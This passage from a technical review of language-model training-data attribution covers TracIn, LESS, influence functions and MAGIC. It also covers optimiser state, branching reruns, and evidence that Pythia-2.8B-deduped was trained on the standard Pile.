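Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores, about 8% of the data, cut the rate to 2.86%, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67%. This is good evidence that the selected pairs helped cause the behaviour. They probably weren't the only cause, since the rate did not fall to the SFT checkpoint's level.

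Swapping the same 30,000 pairs lowered the rate to 1.66%, a 78% reduction. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of that reduction. Reversing so many labels may weaken everything the model learns from DPO. Consistent with this, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 72.5% to about 68% after either swap, but did not fall when the selected pairs were removed.

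The table's 95% intervals, mostly 0.2 to 0.5 points either side, come from resampling the test prompts and do not cover variation between training runs. The three results for random removal differ by up to 1.5 points, so a gap of that size between two methods may be due to chance. With 3,000 pairs removed, LESS and the judge did better than activation differences. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure an example's local effect, which becomes a noisy guide further down the ranking, but they did not test this explanation.

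They also looked at which of the 20 source models had written the accepted answers in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. Removing every pair with an accepted answer from the four most over-represented models lowered the rate to 2.33%. Scoring each pair against the closest of the 150 individual vectors gave a slightly different four models, and removing their pairs lowered the rate to 1.17%, the best result in the study. But this removed at least 92,000 pairs, a quarter of the data, and the study did not test removing that many pairs at random.

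None of these experiments explains why the model needed a formatting instruction before it would comply. Xiao and Aranguri had the judge score instruction-following along with toxicity, because they thought the pairs taught both together. They say this generally worked less well than scoring toxicity alone, although it gave the lower rate in three of the six comparisons.

### What the ranking cost

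Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activation differences, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language-model judge. The first two figures are based on a price of $2.50 per hour for an H100 processor. The activation method is cheap because it only runs the model forwards on each answer, whereas LESS also computes gradients.

The $30 does not include finding the 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 answers from each of the two checkpoints to each of the 8,000 prompts, with and without the formatting instruction, and had GPT-5-mini grade all 3.2 million answers. At the price per answer implied by the $500, the grading would have cost about $2,100. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the judge did not need them. The $30 price therefore applies to someone who already has good examples of the behaviour. Retraining the model to test the ranking costs extra in every case.

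### Adding up gradients over checkpoints

Most attribution methods use gradients instead of activations. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, the simplest of them. It estimates how much the loss on a test example fell each time the model trained on a particular training example.

Under plain gradient descent, training on example z moves the weights by −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on a test example z′ then falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on z helps with z′. Nobody stores the weights after every step, so the practical version adds up this product at the saved checkpoints:

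```
TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_i  η_i · ∇ℓ(w_i, z) · ∇ℓ(w_i, z′)
```

Here w_i is the i-th checkpoint, η_i is the learning rate around that time, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. Suppose a model has two weights and two checkpoints, and a researcher wants to compare training examples A and B:

| | Checkpoint 1 (η = 0.1) | Checkpoint 2 (η = 0.05) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the test example | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) | |
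| Gradient of A | (3, 0) | (0.2, −0.5) | |
| Contribution of A | 0.1 × (6 + 0) = 0.6 | 0.05 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.02 | 0.58 |
| Gradient of B | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | |
| Contribution of B | 0.1 × (−2 + 1) = −0.1 | 0.05 × (0 + 1) = 0.05 | −0.05 |

According to TracIn, A lowered the test loss by 0.58 and B raised it by 0.05. Someone with only the final checkpoint would have concluded that A raised the loss and B lowered it, because A's score at that checkpoint is negative and B's is positive.

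Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in a real network. They changed the labels of 10% of the images in a training set and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss, which should be large for a mislabelled image. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than 50% for two earlier methods. An early checkpoint ranked more of the mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and a later one ranked more of the trucks there, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. In another experiment, checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more informative than the same number of evenly spaced ones.

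TracIn needs the training data, several checkpoints and the learning rates, which it uses to weight the checkpoints, although Pruthi and colleagues got similar results with equal weights. Barez and colleagues warn that using only selected checkpoints may reduce its accuracy. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Large batches are easy to handle by giving each example its share of the batch's gradient, but Adam is harder because it changes the direction of the step.

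### Adjusting for Adam

Adam divides each weight's step by √v, the square root of the running average of its squared gradients. Suppose that at checkpoint 1, √v is 4 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. Leaving out the running average m for simplicity, B's gradient of (−1, 1) becomes a step of (−0.25, 4). Its dot product with the test gradient changes from −1 to 3.5, so training on B helps with the test example under Adam, although it would hurt under plain gradient descent.

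*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) makes this correction for fine-tuning data. It replaces the training example's gradient with the step Adam would take, using m as well as v. It also replaces the dot product with the cosine. The dot product would favour short answers, because the gradient of a long answer is an average over many tokens and tends to be small. To save memory, *LESS* compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

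*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains that LESS takes m and v from the stored optimiser state. Xia and colleagues produce this state themselves by training a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the data for four passes and saving a checkpoint after each. A researcher can therefore use LESS without the developer's optimiser state, given the weights from before the fine-tuning and the fine-tuning data. However, the scores then describe the short new run, and m and v may have been quite different in the run that produced the released model.

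Xia and colleagues designed and tested LESS as a way to choose data for future training. Training on the highest-scoring 5% of examples often gave better results than training on all 270,000. This shows that the chosen examples are useful for a task, but not that removing them from a past run would have removed an ability. The OLMo 2 experiment is a better test of the effect of removal. In that experiment, LESS did well with 12,000 pairs and poorly with 30,000.

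The optimiser matters for longer runs too. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analyses the errors of attribution methods that follow the training path. It reduces the largest source of error with a formula specific to AdamW, and finds that the learning rate and the length of the path determine the size of another part of the error.

### Predicting the effect of leaving data out

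TracIn divides up the fall in the loss that actually happened. An influence function estimates something different, namely how the finished model would change if an example had been missing. For a model at a minimum of its training loss, the standard estimate is:

```
rise in test loss when z is left out ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)
```

Here n is the number of training examples and H is the Hessian, a table of how each weight's gradient changes when any weight changes. The inverse of H accounts for how the remaining data would move the weights to a new minimum if z were removed.

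Influence functions and TracIn can score repeated text differently. If a sentence about a nurse appears twice in the training data, deleting one copy may change almost nothing, so an influence function gives each copy a low score. TracIn credits both copies. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the two copies together did influence the model. The low score is more useful to a developer who wants to know what deleting a single document would achieve.

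Influence functions need only the final weights and the training data, so they suit releases without checkpoints. But they use the Hessian, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it, for example with EK-FAC. Influence functions also assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers rarely train a large network that far.

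The usual test of such predictions is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers retrain the model many times, leaving out a different random subset of the data each time, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the loss. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tested EK-FAC and TRAK (which compares compressed gradients) on an image classifier and two language models. Both methods mostly scored below 0.4, and for the larger language model they did no better than guessing.

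MAGIC, their own method, avoids the Hessian by treating the whole training run as one long calculation. It gives every training example an adjustable importance, normally 1, and computes how a slight change in that importance would affect the final test loss. It works backwards through the run. At each step it loads the weights, m, v and the batch, calculates how the batch's examples affected later steps, and passes the result back to the step before. It needs only a few saved states on disk because it can recompute the rest from them.

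With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on the image classifier and 0.97 on a 2-billion-weight model during LoRA fine-tuning. Its accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the method extrapolates from very small changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the compute needed for the backward calculation as comparable to training, while Ilyas and Engstrom put it at three to five times the compute of training for every test example.

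MAGIC also needs a training run that responds smoothly, so that doubling a small change in an example's importance roughly doubles the effect. Many standard runs do not respond this way. Starting the calculation a few hundred steps into training can solve this, but the explanation then omits the first few hundred batches.

### Short stretches of pretraining

These tests used small or short runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tried MAGIC on pretraining from scratch, using models with 86 and 152 million weights that learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. On the full run of the smaller model, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and 32-bit floating-point numbers can only reach about 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the scores were not finite. Capping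 the gradient made the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining results was only 0.17 and 0.22 for two seeds, too weak to be useful.

Shorter stretches worked much better. Starting from saved checkpoints of the larger model, Lee and colleagues traced 100 steps at a time before, during and after the model learned to solve a new type of problem. Scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. A simple product of gradients at a single checkpoint, as in TracIn with one term, scored close to zero on the same tests. Longer stretches may fail, since a 400-step stretch in the smaller model scored −0.08, although it also used smaller batches.

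Tracing part of a released model's own pretraining in this way would require the complete training state at the start of that part and the batches in their original order. Pythia's public files include the batches, but only the weights from each training state.

Even a correct ranking of individual examples applies only to the run it came from. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with another seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of the same blocks of text barely correlated with the originals (between −0.01 and 0.09). The broad types of data were more consistent, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every setting.

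To test what the model depended on over a longer period, the researchers continued its training with one type of data removed at a time. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data. However, the worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers. The claim that the model learned a behaviour from worked examples may therefore hold for a repeated run even when the claim that it learned the behaviour from a particular document does not.

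The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Needed besides the final weights | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | checkpoint before the stage, the stage's data | removing 30,000 pairs cut the OLMo 2 behaviour by 62% |
| TracIn | several checkpoints, learning rates, data | near zero with a single checkpoint |
| LESS | weights before fine-tuning, fine-tuning data | removing 12,000 pairs cut the OLMo 2 behaviour by 59%, removing 30,000 by 24% |
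| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | training data | mostly below 0.4 |
| MAGIC, whole run | starting state, ordered data, training code | 0.96–0.97 on small or short runs, 0.17–0.22 on a pretraining run |
| MAGIC, 100 steps | complete state at the start, ordered data, training code | 0.86–0.99 |

### Changing the pronouns in Pythia

A researcher who already suspects a particular property of the data can change it directly, without a ranking. In the pronoun experiment described earlier, Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training for four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens. The original run served as the control because it differed only in the pronouns, whereas two models trained on different datasets would have differed in many other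 ways.

The altered models chose the stereotyped answer less often at every size on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways. The 6.9B model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. Bias on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, also fell, but its scores fluctuated so much during training that Biderman and colleagues question its reliability. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

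This is strong evidence that the pronouns in the last 7% of training can shift the measured bias, but it does not show that the original bias came from that part of the data. All four models trained on the deduplicated Pile and had finished a first pass through its 207 billion tokens well before either cut-off, so they had already processed every altered document once with its original pronouns. The bias could have formed at any time during that first pass, and the altered text could still have reversed it later.

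A lower average bias may also hide increases in bias for some occupations. Training on more feminine pronouns should make "she" more likely after most occupations, which would counter the stereotype for mechanics but strengthen it for nurses. Someone who wanted to explain why the model writes "she" after "nurse" would have to measure that case separately, and would learn more from a rerun that changed only the pronouns near "nurse".

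### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A release with no fine-tuning data may still include the model from before the fine-tuning. For some models, comparing the two is enough to work out what the data was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. (Xiao and Aranguri, by contrast, compared two answers within one model.)

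To interpret these average differences, they inserted one into a prompt and looked at which tokens the model then predicted. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the difference, which made it write text similar to its training data. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats in a subliminal learning experiment, "cat" was among the top tokens in the activation difference.

An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also worked in a harder test on ten models, where the researchers compared each one with the base model from before any chat training. The narrow fine-tuning was still visible despite all the other changes.

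The ease of this detection is also a reason for caution. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so a model can lower its loss by representing that topic on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with those of the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two, which suggests that the constant signal was a form of overfitting.

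Broad fine-tuning, such as ordinary chat training, left few clear traces or none. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data weakened the signal considerably, even when that text made up only one part in eleven. With equal parts, the agent could no longer reliably name the topic. The mixing sometimes made the model learn the intended facts less well, particularly the Llama model, which may partly explain the weaker signal.

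A tool that succeeds on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore fail on an assistant whose problem came from a small part of a large and varied dataset. The compliance in OLMo 2 is a more realistic test case because it arose in ordinary post-training, from pairs that nobody planted. Xiao and Aranguri found a second candidate in Olmo 3 7B, where DPO raised the rate of harmful answers to certain role-play prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%, but they have not traced the increase by retraining.

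## Resuming a run and testing claims about it

In the retraining experiments on OLMo 2 and Pythia, researchers restarted a run from a checkpoint and compared the result with the original. If the new run would have drifted from the original even with the same data, the restart caused part of the measured difference. Anyone who repeats part of a run to check its developer's claims faces the same problem.

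### Exact continuation

An exact continuation produces the same weights, bit for bit, as a run that never stopped. It needs the complete saved state, including the weights, Adam's averages m and v, and the position in the data. It also needs the same software and the same division of work among the processors, since both affect how the computer rounds its sums.

*Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) presents a training library designed to give exactly the same result from the same code and data, even if the run loses its machines and resumes later. The library relies on random-number generators that are deterministic to the last bit and on careful control of their state.

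Similar scores do not show that a restart was exact, because two runs that have drifted apart can still round to the same accuracy. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) ran the same continuation twice from each of three checkpoints and required the weights, optimiser state and raw logits to match bit for bit.

*When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) tested how incomplete restarts affect training by interrupting the training of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Runs that restored the full state matched the uninterrupted run exactly. Discarding AdamW's state raised the perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by 0.76 when the interruptions were short and frequent, and by 0.32 when they were long. Restarting m from a scaled-down copy of its old value removed about a fifth of the 0.76 increase on average,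 but made the result worse for one of the five seeds.

Small errors matter most near the start of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small disturbances at this stage reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect diminishes rapidly as training continues.

### Starting from the weights alone

Most releases include only weights, so anyone who continues training has to start m and v at zero. At the first step, bias correction makes m̂ equal to the gradient and √v̂ equal to its absolute value. Their ratio is 1 or −1, so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small or noisy its gradient is. In the worked example of Adam, the reset reversed the step and made it nine times as large.

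The learning rate is a second problem. Training usually ends at a very low rate, at which a model learns little from new data, so developers often raise the rate again, which they call re-warming. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) tested the effect of re-warming alone. The researchers took one checkpoint trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, continued training it on either the Pile or another dataset, SlimPajama, and measured the loss on held-out Pile text.

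| Peak rate after re-warming | Largest rise in loss, same data | Largest rise in loss, new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.0006 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Doubling the peak rate added about 0.1 in both columns, and the models did not recover quickly even on data they had already been trained on. The learning rate probably caused a good part of the forgetting, though someone who saw only the last column might attribute all of it to SlimPajama.

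Researchers disagree about whether re-warming is worth this drawback. *Simple and Scalable Strategies* describes it as important for learning the new data. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) found that any warm-up lowered accuracy and that it was best to let the learning rate fall further from its final value. The two studies differed greatly in how much training they added relative to the original run. The first added 300 billion tokens to 300 billion. The second added 300 billion to 8 trillion, which may be too few to repair the damage from a higher rate. The length of the warm-up seems to matter less. According to *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024), a longer warm-up smooths the temporary rise in loss but hardly changes the final loss.

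Losing m and v does less lasting damage than these temporary jumps suggest. In another experiment, *Simple and Scalable Strategies* discarded the optimiser state whenever training moved to a new portion of the data. The loss rose sharply, but the runs with a constant learning rate recovered immediately. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that resetting the optimiser state just before the final decay worsened the result only slightly for one of the better decay shapes. In the small networks of *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026), replacing v alone changed the loss over the next ten updates. A longer comparison in the same paper, between networks with different training histories, found the largest differences after 10 to 20 updates and no clear difference at the end.

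A developer who wants a good model can therefore often do without the old averages. But they are needed to find out what the original run would have done next, because the weights may differ even after the loss has recovered.

Even weights that compute the same function can train differently. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights and training pushes it upwards. One copy has weights of 1 and 1, the other has 10 and 0.1, so both output 1. After a reset, Adam adds the learning rate, say 0.001, to each weight:

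```
first copy:   1.001 × 1.001  = 1.0020
second copy: 10.001 × 0.101  = 1.0101
```

The second copy's output has moved five times as far. Carrying over m and v and rescaling them to match the weights would not help, since their ratio would still be 1. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) found a similar effect in transformers. Keeping and converting AdamW's averages left a smaller gap between equivalent versions than resetting them did, but the gap was still 0.058 points of perplexity. A program that rescales weights while converting them to another file format could therefore affect later training without changing any of the model's answers.

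SmolLM2's pre-decay checkpoint avoids most of these problems. Training can resume without raising the learning rate, and the published m and v come from training at that rate. Hugging Face suggests running a new decay at the end. The final checkpoint also includes its optimiser state, but anyone who continues from it must either accept a very low learning rate or raise it and lose some of what the decay gained. The pre-decay checkpoint is also more useful for experiments, because researchers can run several decays from it and compare the finished models.

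### Branching experiments

In a branching experiment, several continuations start from the same checkpoint and differ in one respect. One such experiment repeated the end of Pythia's training with changed pronouns. The branches share everything up to the split, so any difference between them must come from the change or from noise. Repeating each branch with different batches shows how large the noise is.

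Truong ran a clean small-scale version with a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 97. From each checkpoint, Truong ran two branches with the same optimiser state, seed and batches, but tripled the weight decay in one of them for 200 steps. Truong repeated each pair with three different sequences of batches and compared the test losses after 500 steps. The effect of the extra weight decay varied much more between checkpoints than between repeats from one checkpoint, with a reliability score of 0.934 out of 1. How a checkpoint responds to a change in training is therefore a measurable property of that checkpoint, at least in this toy model and over this short period.

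Predicting the response without running the branches was harder. Truong used 15 measurements of the weights, activations and optimiser to find pairs of checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. The 16.1% improvement in matching over weight size and loss alone may have been chance, because 30% of placebo tests, which shuffled the additional information between runs, did at least as well.

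When a model's checkpoints are released, researchers can vary which one they start from and compare the results. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a series of OLMo-1B checkpoints on the same instruction data, choosing the best learning rate for each. Although the base model improved throughout pretraining, later checkpoints did not always produce better fine-tuned models. The model fine-tuned from the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on science questions, than the one fine-tuned from the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. The OLMo-7B models showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

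Springer and colleagues point out that the checkpoints come from a single run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. To separate this from the effect of more text, they trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run. Longer pretraining again made the models more fragile, both to fine-tuning and to random noise in their weights. All the runs ended at the same rate, but the longer ones still spent more time at low rates. If the batch size is the same, a schedule stretched over 128 billion tokens has 32 times as many low-rate steps as the same schedule over 4 billion.

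Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility mainly to the falling rate. Their explanation concerns sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. For a loss of ½·s·w² with sharpness s, one step of plain gradient descent gives:

```
w ← w − η·s·w = (1 − η·s)·w
```

The weight settles if the learning rate η times the sharpness s is below 2, and overshoots by more each time if the product is above 2. At a learning rate of 0.001, training can stay only where the sharpness is below 2,000, but at 0.0001 the limit is 20,000. If a model has settled in a sharp region at a low rate, fine-tuning at a higher rate can push it out of that region and make it lose some of its abilities. Adam complicates this account, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that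 language models follow it.

Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of five models with public checkpoints by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models trained with a constant learning rate followed by a decay, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, sharpness stayed level until the decay began and then rose steeply. SmolLM3 checkpoints from that point on also forgot much more during fine-tuning. This timing is hard to explain by the number of training tokens alone, but they say their evidence is correlational.

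A direct test would start two runs from the same pre-decay checkpoint, lower the learning rate in only one, train both on the same text and then fine-tune them. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes close by comparing whole pretraining runs with different amounts of decay. Models with little or no decay often matched or beat the others after supervised fine-tuning, despite worse results before it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changed the sharpness in other ways, using models with 60 million weights. A higher peak learning rate and an optimiser that seeks flatter regions each reduced the sharpness in the direction of fine-tuning. Together these results favour the learning rate as a cause, but they do not rule out an additional effect of longer training.

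### Reinforcement learning at different points in pretraining

Branching can also show how much pretraining a later stage depends on. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) trained their own 1-billion-weight model with the OLMo 2 architecture on 50 billion tokens. They then trained successive checkpoints further on maths problems, using reinforcement learning, SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

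After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it did as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. These results come from successful runs. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds did not improve at all, and Bansal and colleagues left them out of the main figures. A fifth of the pretraining text was high-quality maths, so a model trained on ordinary web text might need much more pretraining to get similar results.

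The effect of reinforcement learning depended on whether SFT came first. Applied directly to a base checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised both the accuracy of a single answer and the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right. After SFT, it still raised single-answer accuracy but lowered the chance that any of the 32 was right. Someone who studied only the usual sequence, with SFT first, might wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning by itself narrows a model's range of answers. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths text to pretraining increased the benefit of reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large.

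*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies reinforcement learning with random rewards, the method that produced puzzling maths gains in Qwen, to 25 pretraining and 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B released by Ai2. Comparing the results from the end of pretraining with those from 5 billion tokens into mid-training can show whether mid-training made the model more responsive to such rewards. Outside researchers can't run this test on Qwen without its earlier checkpoints.

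Researchers with less computing power can start from branches that others have trained. The *Math-Models* release from pre-to-post-olmo contains versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 15 points in training, between 10.5 and 200 billion tokens. At each point, the developers lowered the learning rate on a separate copy before SFT and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not mix finished and unfinished models. The files contain no optimiser state, so others can test the branches but cannot resume their training exactly.

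### Traces of the data order

All these experiments assume that the developer's description of the original run is correct. There is strong evidence against EleutherAI's statement that it trained Pythia-2.8B-deduped on the deduplicated Pile. The first sign came from a test designed to find out whether one model derives from another.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on models remembering recent training text slightly better than older text. A researcher takes a sample of training sequences, measures the probability the model gives to each, and computes the rank correlation between these probabilities and the order of the sequences in training. If the developer shuffled the data and the model has no connection with the training run, the correlation should be close to zero.

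The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. For a correlation ρ over n sequences, the test statistic is approximately ρ·√n. With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 sequences it is 1, and a value at least that large occurs by chance about 16% of the time (the p-value). With a million sequences it is 10, and the p-value falls to about 10⁻²³. Some texts are much easier to predict than others, so Kuditipudi and colleagues also subtract the scores of an unrelated model, and then need only about a tenth as many tokens.

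Traces of the training order usually survive fine-tuning. Of more than 40 models derived from Pythia or OLMo, all but six had a p-value of at most 10⁻⁸. Despite its name, Pythia-2.8B-deduped had probabilities that followed the order of the standard Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The order of the documents is better evidence than their text of which version a model was trained on, because the two versions of the Pile share most of their documents.

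Such a p-value practically rules out coincidence, but it does not show that the whole run used the standard Pile, because a model that switched datasets partway through could also produce a strong correlation. The calculation also assumes that the texts were shuffled randomly. If a developer had put easier texts last, an unrelated model would also assign higher probability to the later texts.

The researchers also tested text when they had no access to the model that wrote it. One method counts short phrases shared with each training batch and needs several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive method repeats the last part of training from an intermediate checkpoint with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained models do. In small models, this worked with a few hundred tokens. Few other provenance tests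 need more than the final weights.

### Replaying Pythia-2.8B-deduped

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes a second test of the same model. Its author trained from the published step-0 weights, once on the standard Pile and once on the deduplicated Pile, and measured which result was closer to EleutherAI's checkpoint. Using the published weights meant that differences in initial weights could not affect the comparison. This also required an uncorrupted copy of the model, and the author confirmed that several copies of the standard 2.8B version are corrupted.

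EleutherAI confirmed which versions of PyTorch and other software it had used, but the author could not match the hardware. The original run used 64 processors, which each handled 16 of the 1,024 sequences in a batch and then averaged their gradients. With only 8 or 16 processors, the author had to use gradient accumulation, in which each processor works through several smaller groups of sequences in turn and adds up their gradients before the optimiser changes the weights.

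| Processors | Groups per processor | Cosine, standard | Cosine, deduplicated | Distance, standard | Distance, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.999994 | 0.999992 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.999984 | 0.999982 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

All the replays came very close to the published checkpoint, and the best two cosines correspond to angles of about 0.20 and 0.23 degrees. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between weights. Replays on the standard Pile came closer on both measures in every row.

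However, the hardware setup mattered more than the data. The deduplicated replay with 8 groups came closer than the standard replay with 16, so only comparisons within a row are fair. In exact arithmetic, the number of groups would make no difference, but each grouping rounds the gradients slightly differently, and these differences can grow from step to step. The author quotes this explanation from Claude, an AI model, and did not test it. The number of processors may also matter. For the standard Pile, a replay with 8 groups on 8 faster processors had a distance of 2.69, close to the 2.72 with 16 groups and well above the 2.36 with 8 groups on 16 processors.

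As a control, the author replayed the first 1,000 steps of Pythia-70M-deduped, whose label nobody doubts. This time the deduplicated Pile came closer, with a distance of 3.89 against 5.06 for the standard Pile at step 128, and 113 against 122 at step 1,000, so the method doesn't always favour the standard Pile. The 2.8B model was also more similar to the standard version of an earlier Pythia run than to the deduplicated version at all four steps tested. That comparison is weak, as the author says, because at step 64,000 the two earlier models resembled each other more than either resembled the 2.8B model, even though they had different training data.

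The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". An exact match with the published weights would have settled the matter, but no replay produced one, and the 2.8B test compared only two candidate datasets. The distance also depends on the order of the text. In the 70M control, deduplicated text shuffled differently had a distance of 5.14 at step 128, slightly more than the wrong dataset. A small gap between two candidates therefore cannot rule out a third dataset or another order.

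The data-order test fills part of this gap, because it found a trace of the standard Pile's order. The two methods also rely on different evidence, one on the model's predictions and the other on its weights. Together they make it very likely that the label is wrong. Anyone comparing model sizes in the deduplicated series should leave out the 2.8B model, since it may differ from the others in data as well as size.

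### Checking a developer's account

The Pythia replay suggests a general way to check claims about training. The developer saves complete states at regular intervals, records the batches used between them, and publishes a hash of each state during the run. An inspector later picks some intervals, loads the state at the start of each, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next saved state. Because the hashes are public, the developer cannot replace the states afterwards without detection.

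Repeating a random sample of a run's intervals takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, but it can miss misreporting that affects only a few intervals. Suppose a run has 143 intervals and the developer has misreported five. An inspector who repeats ten random intervals, about 7% of the training, has a 31% chance of including at least one of the five. Repeating 50 raises the chance to 89% but takes about a third of the original run's compute.

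Rounding causes a more basic problem. Honest replays will not match unless the inspector can reproduce the original hardware and software exactly, so the inspector has to allow some distance. If the limit were 4, all six Pythia replays in the table would pass, although at least three used the wrong data. A limit of 2.5 would reject the wrong dataset every time, but also two of the three replays on the standard Pile. A dishonest developer could exploit a generous limit by fabricating a series of states with steps small enough to pass. Training code that gives bit-for-bit identical results avoids this problem, but only if the inspector has a matching machine.

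A series of weight checkpoints without optimiser state is much harder to check. The inspector would have to start every interval with m and v at zero, so they could not tell whether a mismatch came from the reset or from a false claim.

A perfect match shows only that the recorded batches turn one state into the next. To rule out undisclosed data, an inspector must replay every interval and also check the starting point. If the supposedly random starting weights came from an earlier model, everything after them could match while the most important part of the training remained hidden. The developer can address this by publishing the seed and the code that generated the starting weights.

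The inspector also needs the training data, which many developers will not share. As a partial solution for their own test, Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that the developer disclose the order of only some documents, such as the Wikipedia articles. An outsider could then check whether a model carries traces of that order, but would learn nothing about the rest of the data.

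## What the optimiser's running averages reveal

Researchers can use m and v as measurements, as well as to continue a run exactly. For every weight, v gives the typical size of recent gradients, which indicates how strongly the loss responds to that weight. Someone with only the weights would need suitable text and extra computing to get similar numbers. The usefulness of v depends on how closely it matches the statistic researchers would otherwise compute and how much of the run it covers.

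### The Fisher diagonal and v

The Fisher diagonal estimates, for each weight, how much the model's predictions change when that weight changes. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, compute it from N training examples:

```
F_j = (1/N) · Σ_n  E_y[ (∂ log p(y | x_n) / ∂w_j)² ]
```

Here p(y | x_n) is the probability the model assigns to output y for input x_n, and E_y is an average over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. If only weight j changes, by a small amount δ, the divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½·F_j·δ². With F_j = 8, a change of 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.04.

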